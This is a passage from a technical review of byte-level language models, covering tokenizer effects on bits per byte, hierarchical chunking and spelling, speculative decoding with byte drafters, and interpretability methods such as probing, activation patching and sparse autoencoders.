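For a byte model, the untrained score is log₂ 256 ÷ 1, or 8. For SUBWORD-1B's tokenizer it is log₂ 49,152 ÷ 4.56, or about 3.4. The second score is lower because the tokenizer already reflects which strings are common, even though neither network has learned anything. On English web text, the untrained score is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000.

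Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can have all three of these desirable properties: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte has only the first two. It is therefore a sound way to compare how well complete systems, including their tokenizers, predict text, but it doesn't isolate what the network learned. Subtracting the head start of 4.6 bits from the final scores can't correct for this, because a byte model learns the most common strings early in training.

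A lower score also doesn't guarantee better performance on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and accuracy was −0.30 on GSM8K, the maths test, and +0.02 on BLiMP, a test of grammar. A strong negative correlation would mean that lower loss goes with higher accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, much of the difference in loss between tokenizers came from how much probability a model gave to the listed answers as a group, but accuracy depends only on which of those answers gets the highest probability.

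So the difference between 0.756 for the subword Transformer and 0.755 for H-Net is not evidence that either is better. The gap between the flat byte model and H-Net is more reliable, because both predict bytes and H-Net is also 9.5 points more accurate on tasks. Wang and colleagues report that byte models do better than subword models of the same size on standard text tasks, so that finding doesn't rest on bits per byte alone. The comparison of fixed chunks with spaces and nearly all of Gigant and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem, because every model in them predicts bytes.

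### What chunking does to spelling

Chunking does the most harm on tasks that depend on individual letters. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained models that differ in which layers work on bytes and which on words. The word-level layers update only positions selected using spaces and similar characters, and leave the states of all other bytes unchanged.

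The smaller models have 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, and were trained on one billion words. Edman and Fraser then trained them on CUTE's spelling exercises, with 500 examples of each kind, either alone or mixed into ordinary text so that they made up 1% of it. The general score is the average over three tasks. Speed and memory are measured during training, relative to the flat byte model.

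| Layers from input to output | CUTE, exercises only (%) | CUTE, mixed with text (%) | General tasks (%) | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 byte | 94.0 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 byte, 6 word, 5 byte | 78.5 | 23.0 | 37.7 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| 5 byte, 6 word, 1 byte | 16.6 | 27.4 | 40.5 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| 1 byte, 10 word, 1 byte | 0.0 | 0.2 | 39.8 | 2.17 | 0.42 |
| The same, but attention on bytes in all layers | 64.0 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
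| The same, but feed-forward steps on bytes in all layers | 1.4 | 3.8 | 39.2 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| 12 subword | 35.5 | 23.1 | 42.4 | 2.21 | 0.92 |

The two rows before the last separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward step (the MLP). Restoring attention to every byte recovered much of the spelling ability, but restoring the feed-forward steps recovered almost none. This makes sense because a model that swaps two letters has to fetch each one from its own position, and only attention can do that.

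It also suggests a useful compromise, which is to run attention on bytes and the feed-forward steps on words. Pagnoni and colleagues note that feed-forward layers account for most of the computation in large models, so this design should save more as the model grows. In these small models, it trained only 1.31 times as fast as the flat one.

The larger models have 24 layers, about 400 million parameters and four billion words of training text:

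| Layers from input to output | CUTE, exercises only (%) | CUTE, mixed with text (%) | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 byte | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 byte, 12 word, 1 byte | 91.7 | 51.2 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| 6 byte and 18 word, interleaved | 91.8 | 44.3 | 2.04 | 0.47 |
| 1 byte, 18 word, 5 byte | 92.0 | 17.8 | 2.04 | 0.47 |
| 24 subword | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.21 | 0.52 |

The arrangement with 1, 18 and 5 layers is the closest to BLT and Bolmo. It scored 92.0% after training on the exercises alone, so a hierarchical model can learn to spell. But it scored only 17.8% when the exercises were a small part of its training, so it seems to need more concentrated practice than a flat model does. The 12-layer byte model used about an eighth as much computation as the hierarchical model and still had a higher average over the two CUTE columns, 62.6% against 54.9%. The hierarchy did not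 lower the average on the general tasks, which was 46.0% against 45.8% for the 24-layer byte model.

Edman and Fraser recommend interleaving byte and word layers, partly because this arrangement improved so much with scale, from an average of 12.7% to 68.1%. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because their main table and appendix differ on which of two 12-layer models is interleaved and which has its word layers in the middle. If the appendix is right, the starting average was 26.4%, not 12.7%.

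All of these models process only English, and the hierarchical ones all use spaces as boundaries. Edman and Fraser warn that using spaces would not suit some languages, and that Chinese, with its many characters and short words, might show a different pattern. They did not test chunks chosen by entropy or by a learned predictor. Such chunks can be shorter than a word and might do less harm to spelling.

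### What a flat model can learn for itself

A tokenizer has two main benefits: it divides the text into useful units and shortens the sequence. A flat byte model can probably learn the first. H-Net learned boundaries as good as spaces using only its loss and a target length, and the gain from start markers remained after the markers were removed. The H-Net comparison suggests that good boundaries reduce loss by about 0.025 bits per byte in English, so a flat model that learned them perfectly would still be well behind a model that shortens the sequence, at equal computation.

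Learning the units does not shorten the sequence. By the tenth layer, a network may have combined the letters of *great* at the final "t", but the eleventh layer still processes all five letters unless the designers remove four of them or pool them after training. Grouped training recovers some of the lost efficiency, but only during part of training. Wang and colleagues' models used it and still had a higher loss than subword models at every budget tested.

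The start markers of Gigant and colleagues could also be used to test whether a flat byte model learns to segment text by itself. Researchers could copy the model at several points in its training, train each copy briefly with and without markers, and compare the losses on text without markers. If the model gradually learns the units by itself, the markers should help the early copies but make little difference to the late ones. Repeating the test with markers in random places would show how much of any gain comes from the units.

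## Can learned chunks make text generation cheaper?

A flat byte model is slowest when generating text, because it runs its whole network for every byte, while a subword model runs once for every four or five bytes. Pooling the prompt doesn't change this, since each new byte still passes through every layer. But many bytes are nearly certain given the ones before them, and a much smaller model might be able to supply those. Wang and colleagues measured how many bytes BYTE-1B predicts with near certainty, and how often a small byte model chooses the same byte.

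### How loss varies from byte to byte

They recorded the loss on each byte of about two million bytes of text. SUBWORD-1B has one loss per token, so they divided each token's loss equally among its bytes. The table gives the percentage of bytes in each loss range, with three public models for comparison.

| | Under 0.001 bits | Under 0.1 bits | Over 4 bits | Over 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYTE-1B | 23.3 | 56.6 | 7.43 | 0.82 |
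| BLT, 1 billion parameters | 25.7 | 59.2 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| H-Net, one level of chunks | 22.5 | 55.8 | 7.53 | 0.88 |
| SUBWORD-1B | 1.5 | 16.3 | 2.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (subword) | 6.5 | 27.2 | 1.18 | 0.09 |

A loss of 0.1 bits means the model gave the correct byte a probability of about 93%, and a loss of 4 bits means about 6%. BYTE-1B therefore predicts more than half of all bytes with near certainty, but it also gives a very low probability to about three times as many correct bytes as SUBWORD-1B does.

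BLT and H-Net use chunks by design, yet their losses are distributed almost exactly like those of BYTE-1B. This uneven distribution seems to be a general result of predicting text one byte at a time, so it is not evidence that a flat model has formed chunks.

### Averaging the losses over tokens

In the earlier example of "(space)great", a byte model's losses were 1, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 bits, and a subword model scored 1 bit per byte. Averaging the byte model's losses over the token also gives 1 bit per byte. Wang and colleagues averaged BYTE-1B's losses within each of SUBWORD-1B's tokens across the whole text, and the resulting distribution closely matched SUBWORD-1B's. Averaging doesn't change the total loss, but it removes most of the difference between the two distributions because a typical token combines one or two bytes that are hard to predict with several that are easy.

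Groups of four bytes matched less well, although four bytes is close to the average token length. They left too many bytes with average losses near zero and too few with very high ones. A likely reason for the excess near zero is that some groups fall entirely within the easily predicted part of a long word. Suppose "(space)wonderfully" is one token of 12 bytes with losses of 1, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and then six zeros. The token's average is 1 bit per byte, but the three groups of four average 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The shortage of high losses probably comes from very short tokens. If a rare one-byte symbol is a token by itself and has a loss of 8 bits, its average is 8 bits per byte, but in a group with three easily predicted neighbours the average is only about 2.

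So a tokenizer's boundaries suit the byte model's losses better than arbitrary ones do. Wang and colleagues repeated the averaging with the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 tokenizers and got similar results, as one would expect from tokenizers that share most of their boundaries. But they took all these boundaries from external tokenizers and did not use any read from BYTE-1B's attention or hidden states.

Averaging also doesn't show where in a token the hard-to-predict bytes are. Losses of 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 1 have the same average as losses of 1, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty concentrates near the boundaries of the learned structures. This is plausible, because losses rise at the starts of words, but they did not check it against BYTE-1B's attention maps.

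### Drafting with a small model

Speculative decoding uses a small model to reduce the number of times a large one has to run:

1. The small model, or drafter, writes several symbols one after another.
2. The large model reads the whole draft in one pass. It can process all the positions together because the draft, like a prompt, supplies every symbol in advance.
3. The procedure compares the draft with the large model's own choices from left to right and accepts each symbol that matches.
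4. At the first mismatch, it substitutes the large model's choice and discards the rest of the draft. If everything matches, the same pass supplies one extra symbol.

Suppose the text so far is "the gr", the drafter proposes "eat wo", and the large model would have written "eat wa". The procedure accepts the first five bytes, "eat w", and replaces the "o" with "a". One pass of the large model has produced the same six bytes it would have written alone.

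This version applies when the large model always picks its most probable symbol. If it samples instead, the procedure accepts a drafted symbol *x* with probability min(1, π(*x*)/ρ(*x*)), where π is the large model's probability and ρ the drafter's, as *Factorization-Error-Free Discrete Diffusion Language Model via Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and π = 0.4, the chance of acceptance is 80%. After a rejection, the procedure draws a replacement from a corrected distribution, so the output follows the large model's probabilities exactly.

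Generating text in chunks saves mostly on memory traffic. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that loading a model's weights and stored keys and values often takes up most of the generation time. A pass over ten symbols loads the weights once, just as a pass over one symbol does.

### How often the models agree

Wang and colleagues tested drafters with about 200 million and 50 million parameters, none of which they had trained for drafting. They paired byte drafters with BYTE-1B and subword drafters with SUBWORD-1B.

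| Drafter and type | Acceptance rate *a* (%) | *a*/(1 − *a*) | Accepted symbols per pass | Accepted bytes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200M, byte | 90.6 | 9.64 | 9.527 | 9.527 |
| 200M, subword | 74.1 | 2.86 | 2.831 | 9.523 |
| 50M, byte | 84.6 | 5.49 | 5.471 | 5.471 |
| 50M, subword | 62.0 | 1.63 | 1.618 | 5.111 |

With either drafter, BYTE-1B accepts about 3.4 times as many symbols per pass as SUBWORD-1B, but the subword model's accepted tokens average more than three bytes each. The two models cover almost exactly the same amount of text per pass with the larger drafter, and the byte model covers 7% more with the smaller one. Drafting can thus offset the byte model's extra passes, but gives it little or no advantage over a subword model that also uses a drafter.

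The third column shows that the length of the accepted runs adds nothing to the acceptance rate. Suppose that the models compare *n* symbols. They agree on *an* of them and disagree on (1 − *a*)*n*. Every pass ends at a disagreement, so there are (1 − *a*)*n* passes, and

mean accepted run = *an* ÷ ((1 − *a*)*n*) = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

The measured runs are slightly shorter because a pass also ends wherever a document ends.

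This derivation doesn't depend on where the disagreements fall. If 20 bytes contain two disagreements, at positions 10 and 20, the accepted runs are 9 and 9 bytes long. If the disagreements are at positions 1 and 20, the runs are 0 and 18 bytes long. The mean is 9 in both cases, and it would still be 9 if every disagreement came in the middle of a word. So we can't use the figure of 9.527 to test whether chunk boundaries cause the rejections.

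Wang and colleagues show that the models agree most often on bytes with low loss. Since loss rises at the starts of words, rejections are probably more common there. Researchers could check this by comparing the share of rejections that fall on the first byte of a word with the share of all bytes that begin a word.

### Why this is not yet a speedup

In this experiment, both models chose each next symbol after reading the actual evaluation text up to that point, not text they had generated. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the text continues "the cat" and, after "the ", both models choose "d". This counts as an acceptance because they agree, but at the next position both read the "c" from the text. In real decoding, the "d" would stay and the models would continue from it. Runs on generated text could be longer or shorter, and Wang and colleagues note that their figures are not an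 upper bound.

The simulated drafts also had no maximum length. Each continued until the first disagreement, which a real drafter can't detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for drafts of at most *k* symbols:

expected symbols per pass = (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*).

The result includes the symbol that the large model supplies and assumes that every drafted symbol has the same, independent chance of acceptance. Limiting drafts to eight symbols lowers the result from 10.6 to 6.3 for the byte model with the 200M drafter, but only from 3.9 to 3.6 for the subword model. A byte drafter therefore has to produce much longer drafts than a subword drafter to get the full benefit.

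Those drafts take time too. Per pass, the byte drafter would have to run about 10.5 times and the subword drafter about 3.8 times, even if each stopped exactly at its first mistake. Counting the parameters that the hardware loads gives a rough comparison of the cost:

- byte: 10.5 × 0.207 + 1.022 = 3.2 billion
- subword: 3.8 × 0.256 + 1.109 = 2.1 billion

By this estimate, the pair of byte-level models loads about 50% more for roughly the same amount of text. A smaller drafter would reduce the difference but would also shorten the accepted runs.

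The same acceptance rate can also produce different speedups in different models. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models an acceptance rate of 80% and finds that throughput rises by 66% for Llama 3 70B but doubles for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several drafting methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Checking the drafts took most of the running time, and the measured gains fell well short of the theoretical limits.

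### Drafting past chunk boundaries

A hierarchical model already has a small byte decoder that can draft text. BLT normally runs its main network again whenever a new chunk begins. In the variant that Kallini and colleagues call BLT-S, the decoder keeps writing past the chunk boundary until it has produced a fixed number of bytes, and the full model then checks them. BLT-S needs no further training, and with greedy decoding its output is the same as BLT's.

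The other variant, BLT-D, learns to fill in a block of masked bytes, often several at a time. This is faster than writing one byte after another, but the bytes may not fit together. BLT-DV uses the same model to check them. The table shows results for French-to-English translation with about 1.5 billion parameters. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

| Method | BLEU | Decoder passes | Main network passes | Estimated reduction in weights loaded (%) |
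|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | 33.08 | 512 | 250 | 0 |
| BLT-S, 4-byte drafts | 33.08 | 526 | 212 | 12 |
| BLT-S, 8-byte drafts | 33.08 | 558 | 125 | 38 |
| BLT-S, 16-byte drafts | 33.08 | 664 | 79 | 49 |
| BLT-D, 4-byte blocks | 30.53 | 213 | 128 | 51 |
| BLT-D, 16-byte blocks | 25.55 | 100 | 32 | 86 |
| BLT-DV, 16-byte blocks | 27.84 | 80 | 80 | 71 |

Checking the drafts doesn't bring BLT-DV back to 33.08, because checking reproduces what the retrained model would write by itself, and retraining made that model worse. Across all tasks and sizes, BLT-S reduced the estimate by up to 77% with no loss in quality, and BLT-D reduced it by up to 92% with some loss.

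These percentages are estimates, not measured times. Kallini and colleagues multiplied the number of passes by the size of each component, assuming that few users share the hardware and that loading weights takes most of the time. They leave timing in an optimised system to future work.

The results also suggest that chunk boundaries are a poor guide to where a draft should stop. In this task, BLT ran its main network 250 times for 512 bytes, so its chunks averaged about two bytes. Drafts of eight bytes crossed several boundaries, yet the full model accepted 91% of the drafted bytes. The next byte is uncertain at a boundary, but the small decoder often still predicts it correctly.

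### Measured speedups

*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (Owodunni, Okocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts text one learned chunk at a time. The model has 373 million parameters and learns its chunk boundaries during training. One output predicts the next byte as usual, and a second predicts the following bytes in parallel from the previous chunk's vector, which is copied to each upcoming position. When a separate hierarchical model of the same size checked the drafts, generation was 2.1 to 2.3 times as fast as with the checking model alone. This comparison may overstate the speedup, because the baseline apparently reruns its main network for every byte, whereas a more efficient version reuses the last result until a chunk ends.

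Grivas, Loconte and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits*, draft windows of fixed length instead. A model that predicts several bytes independently can mix two answers. If *Cape Town* and *Pretoria* are equally likely, for example, it can produce "Cretoria". Their method addresses this by giving a probability to the whole window, so that the choice of one byte affects the others. It generated text 1.17 times as fast as independent prediction. They applied it to EvaByte, a flat model with 6.5 billion parameters that had already learned to predict eight bytes ahead, and to a byte version of Llama 3.2 3B.

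Zhang and colleagues also trained a fixed-length drafting layer for their flat byte conversion of Qwen3.8-27B. The table compares each system with byte-by-byte generation.

| | What the drafts follow | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Owodunni and colleagues, 373M | Learned chunks | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Grivas and colleagues, EvaByte 6.5B | Fixed windows | 5.15 |
| Grivas and colleagues, byte Llama 3B | Fixed windows | 2.24 |
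| Zhang and colleagues, 27B | Fixed windows | 3.3 for one text, 1.8 for 16 at once |

The models and hardware differ too much to rank the methods, but the largest speedup comes from a flat model whose drafts ignore chunks. Owodunni and colleagues didn't test their method with the boundaries moved, so their gain may come mainly from predicting several bytes in parallel. With checking, their throughput also rose by 29% to 37% as the maximum draft grew from three bytes, about the average chunk length, to seven or eight.

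In *MambaByte* (2024), a subword model drafts text and a byte model checks it. If the byte model rejects the draft in the middle of a word, it continues alone until it reaches a boundary such as a space, where the subword model can start drafting again.

In a pilot by Zhang and colleagues, the drafting layer predicted the first byte correctly 93.5% of the time, but generation was only 20% faster. Drafts ran up to 15 bytes, and the model would have accepted about nine on average if accuracy had stayed at 93.5%. Instead, accuracy fell to 40% by the end of the draft, and the model accepted 5.33 bytes per round. The later version, with drafts of eight bytes, accepted 5.7 and achieved the speedups in the table.

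None of those speedups is measured against a subword model. Without drafting, the byte version of Qwen3.8-27B generates about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second as the original subword model. Even a 3.3-fold gain would leave it somewhat slower, and the original can use a drafter too. Minixhofer and colleagues report that the chunk-based Bolmo comes close to subword models in generation speed and can run even faster with longer chunks.

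## What can an interpreter conclude from these signs?

Evidence of word-like units inside the network has to come from its internal states. Faster byte generation is not enough, because drafts of fixed length also speed it up. Every method of examining internal states can give a false positive, so the table lists a typical one for each method and a control that would expose it.

| Method | What it can establish | Typical false positive | Control |
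|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Which positions a layer reads | The output hardly depends on the weights | Make the weights uniform and measure the loss |
| Probe | A state contains some information | The probe memorises strings | Random labels, new strings, an untrained network |
| Decoding into a vocabulary | A state resembles a known word's vector | The network is guessing a word it hasn't finished reading | Decode before the last letter, and count hits for absent words |
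| Ablation (removing something) | The network needs what the researcher removed | The removal does general damage | Remove an equal amount at random |
| Activation patching | A state carries information that affects the output | The new state differs in other ways too | Patch from an unrelated word, and from the same word in another text |
| Coarser computation | The coarse version is enough for a task | The task didn't need those layers | Skip the layers, or move the boundaries |

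Attention maps, probes and decoding leave the network running as usual, so they can't show that it uses what they find.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this on recurrent networks with a single attention step. One network attended to "waste" in a negative film review, but different weights that highlighted "was" instead left the prediction the same. Attention also agreed only weakly with gradients, which measure how much a small change to each word would affect the output. The rank correlation was 0.37 on one set of film reviews.

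In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. A likely reason is that a recurrent network's state at "waste" already includes information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that position also covers those neighbours. The same applies to attention on the last letter of a word in BYTE-1B.

Attention computes a weighted sum, so different weights can give the same output. If three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 1. Other weights with exactly the same output always exist if there are at least two more positions than entries in a value vector. Each value vector in BYTE-1B's softmax layers has 128 entries and the copying prompt has about 100 bytes, so exact alternatives are unlikely there, although other weights may give nearly the same output.

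Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also found that some tasks didn't need attention. With uniform weights, the F1 score on a news task fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while on a medical task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. For tasks where attention mattered, they trained a second network to make similar predictions with very different attention weights. They used both sets of weights in a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform ones and 0.700 with those of the second network. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. On another medical task, however, the second network's weights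 worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation, but not the only one.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate concerned recurrent classifiers with one attention step, whereas Transformers have many. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) defends attention in Transformers. It isolates the part of the attention weights that affects the output and reports that this part has a causal role in predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

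In the most recent challenge, *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. They don't measure this structure, so it is hard to know how much survived. They also found that by the middle layers, the state at a position no longer closely resembles its token's input vector, and they conclude that attention maps don't show relations between words.

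The shuffling result is a good reason to distrust maps judged by eye, including those for BYTE-1B. The fading of token identity is less of a problem, because a network that combines bytes into words should show it, as subword models do with token erasure.

### Controls for probes

Abdelhalim and colleagues also trained models to predict the properties people list for a word from that word's input vector. On one dataset the F1 score was 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random values. They say the shuffled scores are nearly as high as the real ones, which overstates the result. But replacing each word's true category with a random one lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain any particular property.

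Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this kind of problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a baseline. In a control task, every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. If *walk* gets the label "adverb", it is an adverb throughout the data. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, which gives the measure

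selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

To test a probe for word boundaries in a byte model, a researcher could give each five-byte string a random label, "end" or "not end", in the same proportions as the real labels. Suppose the probe gets 92% of the real labels right and 85% of the random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 7 points, so it could owe most of its success to memorising strings. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than more complex ones at similar accuracy.

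Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, and that the fixed labels remove ambiguity. For example, the string "press" ends a word in some places but not in *pressure*, while its random label is always the same. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so control accuracy depends on the model's states as well as on the probe.

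This matters for BYTE-1B, whose hashed embeddings look up a vector for every five-byte string. These embeddings would make random labels easy to learn, so the probe could have low selectivity even if the network represents boundaries well. A better test would use strings absent from the probe's training data, as Hahn and Baroni did with new words, and compare the result with that from an untrained copy of the network.

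### When patching misleads

Patching avoids the problem of probes that memorise, because it tests what the network itself does with a state, but the result depends on the layer. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gave models a sentence such as "the actor will see the student", followed by a passive version that ended just before the word *actor*. Replacing a state with one from the same sentence with *linguist* in place of *actor* could make the model answer "linguist". This worked at the noun in early layers and at the end of the prompt in late layers. A researcher who patches only one layer could therefore conclude that a position doesn't matter when the network has already moved its information elsewhere.

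Patching only one direction within a state can create an effect that the network never produces by itself. Suppose a state has two numbers and is (0, 0) for one word and (2, 0) for another. Later layers read only the second number, which is the same for both words.

Replacing the whole first state with the second gives (2, 0), which has no effect because the second number is still 0. Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2:

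new state = (0, 0) + [(2, 0) · *v*] *v* = (1, 1)

The second number is now 1, and later layers respond. The direction appears to carry the word, although the network doesn't use it to tell the two words apart. Patching the whole state reveals the mistake, because if the direction really carried the word, that patch should have an effect too. It also helps to check that the new state resembles states from ordinary text. The same caution applies when researchers remove a chosen direction, as Yang and colleagues did with recovered words.

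### Causal abstraction

A claim such as "the network treats words as units" is a simplified description of the network's computation. Causal abstraction tests such descriptions. The description has a few variables, such as *W*, the word just completed, and the researcher specifies which hidden state should hold each one. The description is right if swapping the values of its variables correctly predicts the effect of swapping the matching hidden states.

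For *W* and a state *h*, the researcher runs the network on a receiving text and a donor text, and checks whether

network(receiving text, with *h* from the donor) = description(receiving text, with *W* from the donor).

The score is the share of text pairs for which the two sides give the same output. The swap is ordinary activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) notes. Here, though, the description has to predict the result in advance, including which parts of the output stay the same.

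A wrong description of a state can pass this test if it predicts the same outputs as the right one. For example, if swapping the state turns *birds* into *boats*, the state might hold a word or just the last five letters. The test therefore needs texts for which the competing descriptions predict different outputs.

### A decisive experiment

The words *introduction* and *reproduction* are a good pair to compare because both have 12 letters and they share the last nine, "roduction". BYTE-1B's hashed strings are at most eight bytes long, so its input vector at the final "n" is the same for both words. Any difference between the states at that position must come from the network's layers.

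The network must copy "gardenintroductionwindow" in the receiving prompt and "gardenreproductionwindow" in the donor prompt. Both prompts supply the first word of the copy, "garden", and the network writes the rest. In the original phrase of the receiving prompt, the researcher replaces the state at the final "n" of *introduction* with the state at the final "n" of *reproduction* from the donor prompt. If that state holds the word as a unit, the network should write "reproductionwindow". Repeating the swap at other positions distinguishes this explanation from two alternatives. The table gives the predictions for a layer late enough for the network to have combined the letters.

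| States replaced | If letters stay separate | If each state holds a window of recent letters | If the last letter's state holds the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "int", the first three letters | "int" becomes "rep" | Partial change | No change |
| "u", the seventh letter | No change | Partial change | No change |
| "n", the last letter | No change | Partial change if the window reaches back 12 letters | "int" becomes "rep" |
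| "w" of *window* | No change | About the same as at "n" | Little change |

The researcher should run the swaps after every layer. If the network combines a word's letters at the last one, swapping "int" should work in early layers and stop working once the final "n" represents the whole word. If it keeps the letters separate, swapping "int" should work until the copying layers have read those letters. Without spaces, the network may not detect the end of the word until it reads part of *window*, so the strongest effect could come a few bytes late. The position of that effect should still shift with the end of the word when the researcher uses longer or shorter words.

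A swap at the final "n" could also fail because other positions hold a second copy of the word. The reverse test replaces the states at the first 11 letters and leaves the state at "n" unchanged. If the network still writes "introduction", the state at "n" was enough.

Several controls are necessary. Taking the state at "n" from *introduction* in a different phrase should change nothing, so any errors would show how much damage a foreign state does. A pair of nonsense words, such as "zibroduction" and "gofroduction", would show whether the network gathers only words it knows. The researcher should also swap in both directions, as *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) does. Its measure of success is

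swap effectiveness = *D*(patched, receiving) ÷ *D*(patched, donor),

where *D* measures how far the patched run's predictions are from those of each unpatched run. A value far above 1 means that the predictions now resemble the donor's. If the patch simply ruins the predictions, both distances are large and the ratio stays near 1.

### Which networks to test

BYTE-1B alone can't show whether ordinary byte training produces word-like units. Wang and colleagues' versions without hashing or grouped training would help, but they still have the wide convolution and recurrent layers. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) includes a plainer network with full attention and a 135-million-parameter core, trained on 20 billion bytes of text. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares Transformers of about one billion parameters that read tokens, bytes, or bytes with one extra symbol. The last of these,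 End-Of-Token-1B, would be a useful positive control if the symbol marks token ends, as its name suggests, because the test ought to find information gathered at the marks.

Researchers should choose a standard of success before running the test. For example, they might require the swap near the word's end to produce the predicted copy in at least 80% of several hundred pairs, and swaps in the middle of words to do so in at most 20%. The possible results would mean different things:

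- If a plain network meets this standard with real words but not with nonsense, it has learned word-like units from bytes.
- If nonsense works equally well, the network gathers stretches of text, but they needn't be words.
- If only networks with hashing or grouped training succeed, the training recipe is responsible.
- If swapping "int" changes the copy up to the layers that do the copying, and swapping the end of the word never does, the network doesn't use word-like units for copying.

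Copying requires only spelling, so a second version should test meaning. The researcher could ask for the capital of France and replace the state at the final "e" of *France* with the state at the final "e" of *Greece*. The answer should change from "Paris" to "Athens". *RomanLens* (2025) describes a similar experiment on subword models. The prompt asks for a Hindi translation of the French word for *sun*, and the state at that word's last token is replaced with the state for *elephant* from another translation prompt. When the replacement is made in layers 0 to 15, the model answers with the Hindi word for *elephant*. The state therefore carries the concept but not the language of the answer.

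### Which byte to read

Until someone runs such a test, the last byte of a word is the best place to start looking for its meaning, since no earlier byte can reflect the whole word. The next few bytes, including the space that Choe and colleagues used, are also worth checking because the network may detect the end of a word late. The best position may differ between layers.

Averaging over all of a word's bytes can hide its meaning. Suppose that only the last of *n* states represents the word, and that the others are equally long vectors unrelated to it and to each other. Then

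cosine similarity between the average and the last state = 1/√*n*.

If the states in a word were unrelated vectors of equal length, their average would be about 0.45 times as long as a single state for a five-letter word and 0.29 times as long for a 12-letter word. Real states within a word are related, so the loss should be smaller, but averaging could still make long words look less distinct than short ones. The way states are combined can also affect a probe's controls. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) found that, in the multilingual subword model mBERT, summing the vectors of a word's pieces gave similar F1 scores to averaging them, but higher selectivity. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) uses an average in its hierarchical byte models as a query that attends to the bytes of a chunk, so some bytes can count more than others.

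An interpreter who probes a model's state at a single byte in the middle of a word may find a meaning that the text doesn't have. After the "r" of *cartoon*, a byte model has read "car" and may represent a vehicle. A probe for vehicles could then detect what the model represents, even though the text mentions no vehicle.

### Comparing features between models

A probe looks for a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them. With *x* as the state,

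*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) and reconstruction = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the matrices *W* and vectors *b* to reconstruct *x* from few active features. Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on a byte language model. The closest work is on biological sequences, where models often have one position per nucleotide, the equivalent of a letter.

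*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) labels each nucleotide by whether it lies in a known binding site for regulatory proteins, then scores each feature of the DNA model HyenaDNA against those labels by precision, recall and F1. The same method would work for a byte model, with labels for the last byte of each word or morpheme.

Pooling a feature's activity across positions complicates interpretation in other biological studies. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) averages each feature over a whole region of DNA, and sometimes its surroundings, so a feature that is strongly active at one boundary can look the same as one that is weakly active everywhere. The paper treats the resulting associations as descriptive, not validated. *SAE-RNA* (2025) warns that its features may depend on the layer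 and the pooling method.

For byte models, it might help to train separate autoencoders on word-final bytes and on all other bytes. *DLM-Scope* (2026) does something similar for diffusion language models, which fill in masked text. It trains one autoencoder on masked positions and another on visible ones.

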